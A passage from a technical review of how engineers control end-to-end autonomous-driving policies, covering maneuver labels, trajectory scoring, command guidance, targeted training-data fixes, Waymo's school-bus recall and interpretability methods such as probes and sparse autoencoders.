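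In *DriveMA*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA first to predict labels alone and then to write a label followed by a path. They tested it on Waymo's WOD-E2E scenes, using a score based on human ratings. A version that predicted only the path scored 7.741. Writing the label first raised the score to 7.804, and adding the preliminary label training, which also included questions about driving decisions, raised it to 7.893. These gains in driving quality are modest, and they could occur even if nobody could use the labels to control the car.

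*ManeuverFlow* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the predicted maneuver, using it to decide how many candidate paths of each kind to generate. It sorts recorded paths into eight families by displacement, heading and change of speed. A network estimates how well each family suits the scene, keeps the top three, and divides 64 candidate paths among them in proportion to the estimates. If the estimates near the van were 90% for driving straight, 7% for moving left and 3% for braking, the planner would generate 58, 4 and 2 candidates. A separate component then predicts each candidate's safety, progress and comfort, and may choose one from any of the three families.

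The top three families included the one closest to the human driver's path in 98.3% of test scenes, compared with 87.2% for the top choice alone. Keeping three families therefore preserves many maneuvers that a single label would rule out. An engineer could in principle force a maneuver by assigning all 64 candidates to one family. Wei and colleagues report a NAVSIM score of 90.6 for driving quality, but their main tests don't measure the response to a forced maneuver.

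### Scoring a fixed set of paths

Trajectory scoring needs no names for maneuvers. The planner rates many candidate paths, some of which stop behind the van while others go around it, and the choice of path settles the maneuver. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, built such a planner in four steps:

1. They sampled 700,000 recorded paths, each four seconds long, and grouped similar ones. The centers of the groups became a fixed set of 4,096 or 8,192 candidates.
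2. For every training scene, a simulation with exact information about the road and traffic scored each candidate on collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress.
3. The network, which receives only sensor data and the car's own status, learned to predict these scores. It has a separate output head for each criterion and another for similarity to the human driver's path.
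4. While driving, the planner combines the predictions into a cost and picks the candidate with the lowest one.

The cost of a candidate is

−[w₁ log S_im + w₂ log S_NC + w₃ log S_DAC + w₄ log(5·S_TTC + 2·S_C + 5·S_EP)],

where each S is a predicted score. The subscript "im" stands for imitation, and the others are NAVSIM's criteria: no at-fault collisions (NC), drivable area (DAC), time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress (EP). The logarithm makes the cost very large when a score is close to zero, so a path that will probably cause a collision can't easily make up for it with a smoother ride.

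Engineers set the weights *w* after training and can change them without retraining the network. With 8,192 candidates, tuning the weights raised the NAVSIM score from 83.0 to 85.7. The best settings gave imitation a weight of 0.01 to 0.1, compared with 0.1 to 1 for avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area. Separate heads also worked better than training a version to predict the total score, which got 80.2.

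NaviHydra, a planner from Wu and colleagues, has a head for following the route, which Hydra-MDP lacks. It picks the option with the highest weighted sum of scores, using weights including 0.99 for time to collision, 0.25 for route compliance and 0.08 for progress.

The following example uses those three weights with made-up predictions. The command is "straight", and the van is parked just beyond a side street on the right. All other criteria are equal, so the total that matters is

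0.99 ln(TTC) + 0.08 × progress + w ln(route).

| Path | TTC | Progress | Route | Total, w = 0 | Total, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Pass the van and go straight | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.05 | **−0.08** |
| Turn right before the van | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.05 | **0.04** | −0.70 |

With no weight on route compliance, the car turns into the side street, which is the safest path and makes good progress. With a weight of 0.25, or any weight between about 0.034 and 0.77, it passes the van and continues straight. Above 0.77, it stops behind the van, because stopping has a slightly higher route score than passing.

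Within that range, whether the car waits or passes depends more on the progress weight than on the route weight, because both paths stay on the route and have similar route scores. Lowering the progress weight from 0.08 to 0.04 makes the car stop behind the van, with a total of −0.113 for stopping against −0.117 for passing.

However, a weight gives less precise control than a label. The lower progress weight applies in every scene, so the car might also hesitate at junctions where nothing is in the way. Changing a weight also can't add a path to the candidates or correct a head's error in estimating the gap beside the van.

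### Strengthening a command while the network plans

Classifier-free guidance, the option NVIDIA offers for Alpamayo, multiplies the difference between the paths planned with and without the command by a factor *w*. Engineers train one network to plan both ways by hiding the command in some of the training examples. *GuideFlow* (2025) hides it with a 20% probability.

Suppose the path without a command ends 0.2 meters to the left, and "change lane left" moves the end point to 1.2 meters. With *w* = 1, the path still ends at 1.2 meters. With *w* = 3, it ends at 0.2 + 3 × 1.0 = 3.2 meters, nearly a full lane to the left. With *w* = 5, it ends at 5.2 meters, which may be off the road. The calculation includes no check for obstacles or road edges.

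Guidance also takes almost twice as long, because the network has to run twice. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Centroid Steering*, avoid the second run by preparing the adjustment in advance. They run the trained network over its training examples and average its internal features for each command. Subtracting the average over all examples leaves one stored shift per command. If z is the network's internal features for the current scene and command, μ_c the average for that command and μ_g the overall average, the planner uses

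z + γ(μ_c − μ_g).

The best strength they found was γ = 0.1. They tested the method on a model based on SimLingo in closed-loop drives on Bench2Drive. The figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations for the scores.

| Method | Driving score | Success rate | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 86.08 ± 1.76 | 65.78% ± 3.90 | 295 ms |
| Guidance on the path | 86.87 ± 1.58 | 70.57% ± 2.43 | 522 ms |
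| Guidance on internal features | 87.07 ± 0.86 | 70.91% ± 2.20 | 564 ms |
| Latent-centroid steering | 87.18 ± 0.52 | 71.16% ± 1.23 | 286 ms |

The time saving is clear. The difference in driving score is within the variation between runs, but the gain of about five points in success rate is more substantial. On the real drives in nuScenes, the average error fell from 0.90 to 0.85 meters and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.41%.

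It's less clear that the car follows commands better. Hu and colleagues did not swap commands within the same scene, and better driving can also raise the success rate. The steered model was also trained with 30% of its commands hidden, so the comparison with SimLingo does not isolate the effect of steering. The average for "turn left" comes from places where drivers turned left, so the stored shift may include features of intersections and slow driving along with the command.

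Increasing the strength can also make the driving worse. Raising γ to 0.3 lowered the success rate to 68.15%. With two-pass guidance, values of *w* above 5 caused abrupt steering and hard braking.

One of Hu and colleagues' examples closely resembles the van case. Under the command "follow the road", SimLingo planned to go around a vehicle that had stopped temporarily, while the steered model slowed down and stayed in its lane. That was the better choice behind a vehicle about to move off, but behind a parked van it could leave the car waiting indefinitely. Strengthening a command doesn't specify which maneuver it requires.

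### Who decides what counts as a lane change

Researchers define maneuver labels in different ways. Tian and colleagues had people choose maneuvers from a list, and three annotators checked each annotation. *OccVLA* produces labels from calculated accelerations, map lanes and the language model GPT-4o, and people then correct them. Wei and colleagues define their families purely statistically, so a family may not match anything a passenger would ask for.

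DriveMA assigns labels mostly by numerical thresholds. Zheng and colleagues count a path as nearly straight if the car's heading changes by at most 15 degrees and the car never moves 1.5 meters or more sideways. A nearly straight path that ends more than 0.75 meters to the left counts as a slight left shift. A car that moves 1.2 meters left around the van and returns within the five-second path therefore gets the label "straight", the same as if the van weren't there. If the car moves 2 meters and returns, the path no longer counts as nearly straight, but its overall change of heading is too small for the left or right group, so it fits none of the main rules that Zheng and colleagues list.

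Song and colleagues look at only the first 1.5 seconds of a planned path. At 8 meters per second, the car must move more than 1.5 meters sideways in that time and turn by more than 5 degrees to count as going left. A smooth 3.5-meter lane change that takes four seconds moves the car only about 1.1 meters sideways in that time, so it counts as "straight". If the language model chose "change lane left", it and the planner would be scored as disagreeing even though the planner was carrying out the maneuver. Some speed changes fit none of Senna-2's labels, and Song and colleagues mark them "unknown" and ignore them.

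Passing a van also involves more than one maneuver. In *Autoregressive Meta-Actions for Unified Controllable Trajectory Generation*, Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025) point out that a single label for a long interval also covers parts of the path that belong to the next maneuver. For example, a path labelled "change lane left" may include the return to the right. Their model instead predicts a new label for every time step, which also lets someone set the label at a chosen moment.

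Labels that cover less time are harder to predict. Zheng and colleagues found four speed patterns in their training data when one label covered five seconds, but 221 when each label covered one second. Finer labels improved the path when the researchers supplied the correct ones, but brought little or no benefit when the network had to predict them.

### When the path doesn't match the label

A planner can receive the right label but fail to carry it out. In one simulated scene, Senna's language model correctly output "decelerate", but the planner responded too late and the car hit the vehicle ahead. At a green light, an early version of DriveMA output "accelerate" but then planned to keep the car almost still, much as it had been.

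Both teams trained their systems to reduce such mismatches. Senna-2's average F1 score was 0.760, compared with 0.637 for Senna. The score for "left", the direction needed to pass the van, rose from 0.533 to 0.664, still well below the 0.809 for "straight". In risky simulated scenes, drives with an at-fault collision fell from 11.1% to 7.7%, although Senna-2 had also trained in such scenes with penalties for getting too close to other vehicles. In DriveMA, adding a reward for matching the label raised agreement from 88.50% to 98.80%.

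High agreement is weaker evidence of control than it appears, because a system can also achieve it by choosing labels that fit the path. The last stage of Senna-2's training is designed to do this, by adjusting the language model toward the label that describes the planner's path. The checks are also coarse. Both teams group turns with lane changes, so a car that turns left into a side street would pass the check for "change lane left".

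DriveMA's paths almost always match its own labels, but in You and colleagues' tests it hardly ever fulfilled both of two opposite speed requests. A label may therefore describe the path accurately even when the passenger's request has little effect on the label or the path.

A planner that always followed its label would be dangerous too, since the label can be wrong. In another scene, Senna's language model output "accelerate" as a vehicle cut in, and the car collided with it. A correct label can also become outdated. Senna-2's language model can't run ten times a second on in-car hardware, so the planner uses the model's stored output between updates. If an oncoming car appears after the model has selected "change lane left", the planner should stay behind the van, even though an agreement score would count that as an error.

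## Changing behavior by choosing the training data

Engineers can also change how an end-to-end policy drives by changing its training data. A targeted data intervention adds, removes, relabels or reweights training examples to change one behavior. For example, openpilot was taking highway exits that nobody had requested, so comma.ai corrected the labels for exits that its software had missed.

### What the examples specify

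All four operations fit into the training formula once each example has a weight wᵢ. Training then searches for the parameters θ that

minimize Σᵢ wᵢ loss(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ).

Adding an example gives it a positive weight, and removing it sets the weight to zero. Relabelling an example changes its command cᵢ or action aᵢ.

Suppose that 95 of 100 recorded drivers roll past a stop sign at 8 km/h and five stop completely. With a squared-error loss, a network that can't distinguish the two groups learns to pass at the average speed, 7.6 km/h. Counting each full stop 20 times lowers the average to about 3.9 km/h (760/195), so the car still doesn't stop. Removing the rolling drives brings the speed to zero, but the network also loses whatever else it learned from those drives, such as when to pull away.

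In a modular stack, a programmer could instead write a rule that holds the car at a stop sign until its speed reaches zero. Anyone can read from the code when the rule applies, although the car may still misread a sign. A training example has no such condition attached. Take one training step on an example (o′, a′), with the loss ½(F(o′) − a′)² and a step size η. The network's output in any other scene *o* then changes by about

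ΔF(o) ≈ −η (F(o′) − a′) ∇F(o) · ∇F(o′),

where ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. If the two gradients overlap, correcting one scene also changes the other. Engineers want some of this, since a fix that worked only at the recorded stop signs would be useless. But the same step may also slow the car at yield signs, and nobody can tell that by looking at the example.

Developers can measure the effect of new data by training two networks for equally long, one with the data and one without, and comparing them on the target behavior and the rest of their driving.

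### Recovery from the policy's own mistakes

Recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from errors, which is why Codevilla and colleagues injected steering errors while recording.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects such examples from the policy itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. It has four steps:

1. Train the policy on the expert's recordings.
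2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

Learning to recover from errors can reduce the time a policy spends in them. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step. If it never recovers, it spends an average of about 4.9 out of 100 steps in error. If it learns to recover within one step, the average falls to 0.1 steps.

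Labelling is the hard part, because a person would have to specify the right steering for thousands of moments they didn't drive. For ChauffeurNet (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo altered existing recordings instead. They moved the car off its recorded path and generated a smooth path back. Some altered examples led to collisions or took the car off the road, and extra loss terms penalized these outcomes. Plain imitation of 30 million examples had not been enough for complex situations. The version trained with altered examples performed better in simulation and drove a real car. Its input was an overhead view drawn from the output of a separate perception system, and such a view is much easier to alter convincingly than a camera image.

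Simulators that reconstruct real streets now make DAgger practical with camera input. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied it to openpilot's lane-keeping model, which isn't designed for turns at junctions. They froze the part that processes images and trained the remaining 5% of the parameters, first on recorded drives and then with DAgger in a simulator called AlpaSim. A program replaced the expert, supplying a path from each position the policy reached back to the line the human driver had kept. Collecting this data took about 28 GPU-hours, and the final training took about one.

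The share of turns completed in AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51% after training on recorded drives, and to 76% after DAgger. In two other simulators, where the policy had no training, its success rate rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47% over both stages. Leaving out the examples from the policy's own driving lowered these rates by between 9 and 15 percentage points in each simulator. The examples therefore helped well beyond the streets where Gao and colleagues collected them, though they account for only part of the rise from 51% to 76% in AlpaSim.

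A newer variation, *RefineDrive* (2026), also uses the failed plan. During training, the network receives one of its own failed paths and produces a diagnosis, then a safe path. On the road, it plans directly.

### Cartender and the drives nobody took

A car trained on recovery data learns to get back on course, but not to take a different course on request. NavControl supplies alternative routes by scoring candidate paths, Action Dreaming calculates them from simulated scenes, and Chen and colleagues construct them for real WOD-E2E recordings without a simulator.

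For selected moments in a recording, a vision-language model proposes other things the car could have done and an instruction for each. A program turns each proposal into a smooth path that starts at the car's actual position and speed. It then rejects proposals with contradictory meanings, a mismatched starting state, large reconstruction errors, or motion that is physically implausible or uncomfortable. The 2,487 scenes yielded 3,603 feasible instructions with four proposed paths each. Of these 14,412 paths, 8,974 passed the checks. Only the paths from the first two of the four proposals served as training targets.

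When the scene makes an instruction impossible to follow, the training example needs a negative label but no path. An audit by two reviewers confirmed 202 of the 228 negative labels examined. The other 26 (11%) were not confirmed, so some negative labels may teach the policy to ignore instructions it could have followed.

The labels train a gate that controls how strongly language affects the plan. For a scene *s* and instruction *ℓ*, its value is

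g(s, ℓ) = c × p,

where *c* is the confidence with which a language component recognizes the requested maneuver, and *p* is the estimated probability that the scene supports it. If the component is 95% sure that the passenger wants a left turn, but the scene supports one with a probability of only 20%, then *g* is 0.19.

The planner uses *g* as the strength in classifier-free guidance. Because *g* is never above 1, the gate can only weaken the instruction. The planner generates 24 candidates and discards those that break limits on motion or comfort. It then ranks the rest by

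base score + g² × language score,

where the language score lies between −1 and 1. The average *g* was 0.771 for feasible instructions and 0.310 for infeasible ones. At those values, language can raise or lower a candidate's score by at most 0.59 and 0.10 respectively.

The last stage of training changes only the language score. A program rewards candidates whose motion matches the request, especially when the car's motion changes, and training favors candidates with higher rewards than the others for the same request.

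Chen and colleagues tested several versions on 200 pairs of maneuver requests and 96 pairs of speed or timing requests. The table shows paired success and the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), an automated rating of driving quality.

| Training | Maneuver pairs | Speed and timing pairs | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives only | 23.67% | 3.13% | 6.32 |
| With alternative paths | 39.50% | 9.03% | 7.04 |
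| With alternative paths and gate | 45.83% | 12.85% | 6.95 |
| Full method | 57.00% | 35.07% | 7.10 |
| Full method without gate | 41.67% | 0.00% | 7.00 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the data mattered, because the training procedure and budget were the same in both. The alternative paths raised success on maneuver pairs by about 16 points, just under half of the full method's 33-point gain. For speed and timing, most of the improvement came with the reward stage and disappeared without the gate.

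The gate cut the share of infeasible instructions that the policy carried out from 53.36% to 14.18%, and reduced the average drift under such instructions from 3.6 to 0.3 meters. But with a cutoff of 0.5, it detected only 74% of infeasible requests, and 23% of the requests it flagged were feasible. These false alarms help explain why the gate also made the policy carry out fewer feasible requests. The gate doesn't issue a refusal, so a passenger wouldn't learn why the car didn't carry out a request.

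The quality of the added paths is less certain than their ratings suggest. A program rated the paths that passed the checks 8.203 on average, compared with 7.906 for the matching recorded drives, and rated 67% of them above the recorded drive. Neither the ratings nor the checks guarantee that a path avoids collisions or follows its instruction, so a scene labelled feasible may not be. The tests also used frozen recordings, so they couldn't determine whether the car could complete a maneuver once it had begun.

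### The same idea on robots

In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to recordings from mobile robots and robot arms. For the mobile robots, they split each recording into simple movements, such as "turn left" or "go forward". At the points between movements, a vision-language model proposed another instruction that the robot could have followed and the simple movement it would require. For example, if the robot had turned right toward a hallway, the model might suggest turning left toward a door. A small policy trained on the simple movements then generated a new ending for the recording.

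Their argument for the method uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let *a* be the robot's action, *ℓ* the instruction, *o* the camera image and *m* the simple movement. Then

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(m | o) − H(m | ℓ, o),

where H is uncertainty in bits. If every image comes with only one movement, the first term on the right is zero, and the bound guarantees no benefit from reading the instruction. If left and right are equally common for the same image and the instruction always settles which is meant, the bound is one bit. The added examples therefore make the instruction useful for predicting the action. They don't guarantee that the network will use it, and Glossop and colleagues call the connection heuristic.

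In tests with 27 instructions in three real environments, their method doubled the success rate compared with training on the original data. The gain was similar for robot arms on tasks with distracting objects. These tests were stronger than Chen and colleagues' in one respect, because the robots had to carry out the whole movement. But the robots moved at their own pace through walkways and rooms, not through traffic.

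With both methods, the network learns how to begin a new path but gets no examples of correcting an error halfway through. Each new path branches off from a recorded image, and there are no recordings of what the camera would have seen farther along. DAgger is meant to supply these examples.

### Whether a fix stays local

After DAgger training, Gao and colleagues' policy still failed a quarter of the turns in AlpaSim and about half in the other two simulators. They had found that a heading error of a few degrees could decide whether a turn succeeded, so they created more examples of correcting such errors. They pushed the car off course at junctions, labelled the path back, and drew a quarter of each training batch from these examples.

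The fix improved the behavior it targeted. When the researchers pushed the car during 27 AlpaSim turns, the new network completed 23 without incident, compared with 14 for a control network trained equally long without the new data. On ordinary turns in the HUGSIM simulator, however, its success rate was 17 points lower than the control's.

The new network relied more on the route input than the control did. Shifting the route sideways by 1.75 meters moved the new network's planned path by 38% of that distance, twice as much as the control's. In the third simulator, Odyssey, the supplied route can lie meters outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the policy had previously driven cleanly, the new network managed two with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one. Following the route was probably an easy way to reproduce the labelled recoveries, as steering toward target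 points had been for TransFuser.

Gao and colleagues then shifted the route at random while collecting the recovery data, so that the network could no longer rely on the route. This removed the extra reliance and preserved most of the target skill, with 21 of 27 pushed turns completed. Two versions also scored 8 and 9 points higher on Odyssey than the policy they started from. But a control network that trained for just as long without new data gained 5 points, so most of the improvement came from longer training. None of the versions was clearly better than this control.

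A method designed to limit side effects can still have them. In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) freeze the original network and train small add-on layers on its hardest cases. The car uses these layers only in scenes that appear to need them. On Bench2Drive, success at emergency braking rose from 83.33% to 90.00% and at overtaking from 57.77% to 61.25%, but success at merging fell from 58.75% to 53.33%. Differences of this size may be partly chance. For example, success at giving way rose from 40% to 50%, but this could be a difference of one route, since all the scores for that skill are multiples of 10.

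The same team also trained a version to improve its driving scores without continuing to imitate human drivers. On NAVSIM, its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.1 to 99.0, but its progress score fell from 81.8 to 80.9. With imitation restored, the progress score rose to 84.3 and the collision-avoidance score was 98.7.

An average can hide such losses, so it helps to count scenes. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, compared two training methods on 658 NAVSIM scenes that an earlier policy had failed. Their method scored above zero in 93 scenes where the other scored zero, but the reverse happened in 20. The net gain of 73 doesn't show those 20 losses. Because the set includes only scenes the earlier policy failed, the count also can't show whether driving got worse in scenes that policy handled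 well.

Training can sometimes cause broad damage. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that a policy trained by trial and error had a success rate of 55.09% after two passes, the best setting, but 45.12% after longer training. It attributes the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier skills.

Forgetting can start even earlier, when engineers adapt a general vision-language model to driving. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, asked models to name the important objects in 1,000 rare road scenes, before and after such training. They define retention as

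recall after training / recall before training.

Released driving models retained between 30% and 74% of the original recall, and those trained on more varied sources generally retained more. Another language model judged the written answers. The test did not measure driving, so a model might still steer around an object that it no longer mentions.

A good overall score can also hide dangerous behavior. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested a robot-navigation model called X-Mobility at gaps of different widths. After further training of the whole network, the model passed through every passable gap cleanly, and its average score rose from 0.34 to 0.50. But it also drove into all 15 blocked gaps instead of stopping.

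### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo's attempt to stop its cars from passing school buses shows how hard it is to confirm that a targeted fix works on real roads. The fix was a software update, which may or may not have involved new training data.

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US auto safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo passed a school bus with its stop arm out. In its questions to Waymo, NHTSA cited a letter to the company that listed 19 further incidents in Austin and included a request to stop operating when students were being picked up or dropped off.

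Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a fault in which cars stopping or stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the affected software from the August 20, 2025 release until the November 5 release, so an earlier update may have introduced the fault. According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, all the cars had the new software by November 17.

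The incidents continued, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, is examining cases in Austin from January 12 and 14, 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

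The update didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have made it rarer. The faulty releases were on the road for about three months, while later incidents had up to a year to accumulate. Comparing the rates would require the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period.

Another fault could cause Waymo's cars to drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo first responded by limiting where and when the cars operate. According to NHTSA, this interim remedy consisted of tighter weather restrictions and updated maps, and every affected car had it by April 20, 2026. Engineers can state exactly when such a restriction applies, but it doesn't teach the car to recognize a flooded road.

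## Reading and editing a policy's internal features

A policy's internal features are the numbers the network computes between its sensor input and its planned path. Researchers read them to find out what the policy responds to, and some edit them to change how it drives. Some policies also output written reasons for their driving, but these may not match what happens inside the network.

An attention or saliency map shows which parts of the image the network weights most heavily, and a probe shows what information the internal features contain. But to find out what the path depends on, researchers have to change part of the input or a feature and run the network again.

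### Attention maps and masking

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from a single camera. The network divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and gives the cells weights that add up to 1. Coloring the image by weight produces an attention map. The maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, which human drivers also use.

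A cell with a high weight may still have no effect on the steering. Attention has to cover everything that might matter before the rest of the network identifies it, so it can land on a bush in a spot where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny therefore grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time, and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. On two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the blobs turned out to be spurious. (Masking isn't perfect either, because a black patch is an unusual input and may itself disturb the network.)

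Attention maps can also be too vague to interpret. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added the same kind of attention to Waymo's ChauffeurNet and found that the maps did not make the policy easier to understand.

In a current planner, attention was a better guide to which image cells affect the plan. In *VLG-Drive*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replaced the features of the 5% of image cells with the most attention with the camera's average. This moved the planned points by 0.717 meters on average, compared with 0.066 meters for an equal number of random cells and less than a millimeter for the 5% with the least attention. The test covered only 12 scenes.

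In those scenes, when the command was "left", 36.9% of the attention went to the front-left camera and 23.6% to the front-right one. When it was "right", the shares were 15.1% and 32.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the planner reads the scene differently depending on the requested maneuver. But the two commands came from different scenes, three for each, so differences between the roads could also explain the shift. Changing the command within a single scene would test whether the command itself has an effect.

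*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses masking to build the map itself. The method searches six camera images for regions that reproduce the planned path when everything else is hidden, and that change the path when they are hidden. The team then calculated a risk score from how concentrated each map was. Given one scene where the plan led to a collision and one where it didn't, the score ranked the collision scene as riskier about 77% of the time. The correlation with path error was only 0.30. Computing one map took 3 to 21 minutes, depending on the planner, so the method could help engineers review a drive but is too slow to warn a driver.

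### What probes can and can't establish

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the features of a frozen network. If *h* is the list of features, the probe computes

w · h + b

and answers "yes" when the result is positive. For example, the question might be whether another car will be in a certain spot one second later. If the probe is accurate on new scenes, *h* contains the answer in a form that is easy to extract. The planner may still make little use of that information, as Alpamayo 1.5 did with the stationary obstacles in Cercola and colleagues' tests.

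A probe can also succeed by recovering information that was available outside the network. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained a probe on VAD's planning features to predict when VAD's planned path would be off by more than 2 meters on average. The probe scored 0.868 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that received only the command, the car's own state and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve the score. This classifier has an advantage because the path error is calculated from the planned path, but the result was similar for other failures, such as touching the edge of the road.

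In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this problem by training a second probe on the raw input and counting only the difference between the two probes. Their policies receive vehicle positions and the map as coordinates instead of camera images. The probes predicted where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Before collisions, the signal for the nearby vehicle became strong only in the last second, which was too late to avoid the collision.

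They then used the probes to edit the network, adding a multiple of the weights *w* to a vehicle's features to move those features toward the values that the probe associates with a given future position. In some scenes they moved the vehicle's predicted position into the policy's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. The plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes for a policy trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a motion-prediction model.

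This is evidence that predictions about other vehicles influence the plan inside the network. However, Jeon and colleagues read the plan with another probe, so the figures don't show that the car would drive differently. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) also uses probes to edit internal features, but tests how the edits change a written description of the scene.

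### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers using a probe must decide in advance what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so an SAE rewrites the network's activations as a combination of a few features, in the hope that each has one meaning.

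Let *x* be the list of activations at one point in the network. The SAE encodes it as

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k))

and reconstructs it as

x̂ = W_dec z.

The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK sets all but the *k* highest scores to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative scores. Each column of W_dec is one feature's activation pattern. Training adjusts both matrices to minimize the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

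Suppose only features 12 and 40 are active in a scene, at 2.0 and 0.5. The reconstruction x̂ is then 2.0 times the pattern of feature 12 plus 0.5 times the pattern of feature 40. If feature 12 is mostly active at red lights, researchers may name it "red light". To steer the network, they change the 2.0 to 4.0 or to zero, rebuild x̂, and run the rest of the network on it.

A feature's name is the researchers' interpretation, since training doesn't require features to match human concepts. The SAE's reconstruction is also imperfect, so inserting it into a policy can change the driving even if no one edits a feature.

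*Words in Motion* (2024) is an early example of using SAEs to adjust networks that predict how road users will move. Two studies from 2026 apply SAEs to end-to-end policies.

### Finding the command where the network put it

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner to study. It receives one front-camera image, four seconds of ego history and a command (straight, left or right). The network converts the command and the ego history into a list of 384 numbers, called the query. Four processing blocks then add information from the image to the query. The planner uses the final query to generate 50 candidate paths and picks the one with the best predicted score. Its average displacement error (ADE) on Waymo's WOD-E2E recordings was 1.40 meters, slightly lower than the errors of the three planners the team compared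 it with.

The researchers trained an SAE on the final query, with 384 features of which at most 24 are active at once. They discarded features that were active in very few scenes or in more than half of them, then linked the remaining features that tended to be active together. This produced four clusters with a total of 161 features. One cluster was most active during left turns, one was most active during right turns, and the other two corresponded to slow and fast driving straight ahead. A stricter threshold for linking features preserved the four main clusters, but a looser one merged nearly all the features into a single cluster.

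The most active cluster matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes. The network builds the query from two inputs, one of which is the command, so this match is only weak evidence that the SAE reveals how the network plans.

The large number of straight scenes also raises the overall figure. The match was 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right. These rates imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes had the command "straight", so always answering "straight" would have matched that share.

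In a better experiment, Gagvani and colleagues separated the inputs by running 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three commands and two ego histories. One history was for a stopped car and the other for a car moving at about 6 meters per second. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Command | 26.1% |
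| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Command and ego history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and command in combination | 7.2% |
| Image and ego history in combination | 6.9% |
| All three in combination | 4.4% |

The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combinations with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. A combination has an effect when, for example, the command "left" changes the features differently in different images. The features therefore do more than copy the command and the ego history, although two-thirds of the variation did not depend on the image. These shares depend on the inputs the researchers chose. The image's share would probably have been larger if the two ego histories had been more similar to each other.

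The team looked for features that respond to particular objects by editing 615 camera images with an image generator, leaving the command and ego history unchanged. In one scene, turning a green traffic light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign changed a different set of features and shortened the path. The edits sometimes changed more than the intended object. One added an oddly placed stop sign but also deleted parked cars, so either could have changed the features.

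### Turning up one feature at a time

Gagvani and colleagues next increased one feature at a time in three steps, decoded the result and had the planner generate and score its paths again. They did this for each of the 340 features that were ever active, using up to 64 scenes where that feature was most active. The table lists the best feature for each of five properties of the plan. Effects are in standard deviations (SD), and steadiness is 1 if the property rises with every step.

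| Property | Feature | Effect | Steadiness | Share of effect on this property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 137 | 0.72 SD | 0.94 | 72% |
| Sideways displacement | 326 | 0.43 SD | 0.95 | 85% |
| Curvature | 118 | 0.47 SD | 0.51 | 74% |
| Spread of the candidate paths | 250 | 0.65 SD | 1.00 | 63% |
| Score gap between the top two paths | 228 | 3.03 SD | 0.96 | 60% |

Braking and sideways displacement rose steadily as the researchers turned up the matching feature. Everything else in the scene stayed the same, so this is real evidence that the features influence driving. But the team ranked 340 features on the same validation scenes it used to measure the reported effects, so the best ones will look good partly by luck. Testing them on separate scenes would show how much of the effect remains.

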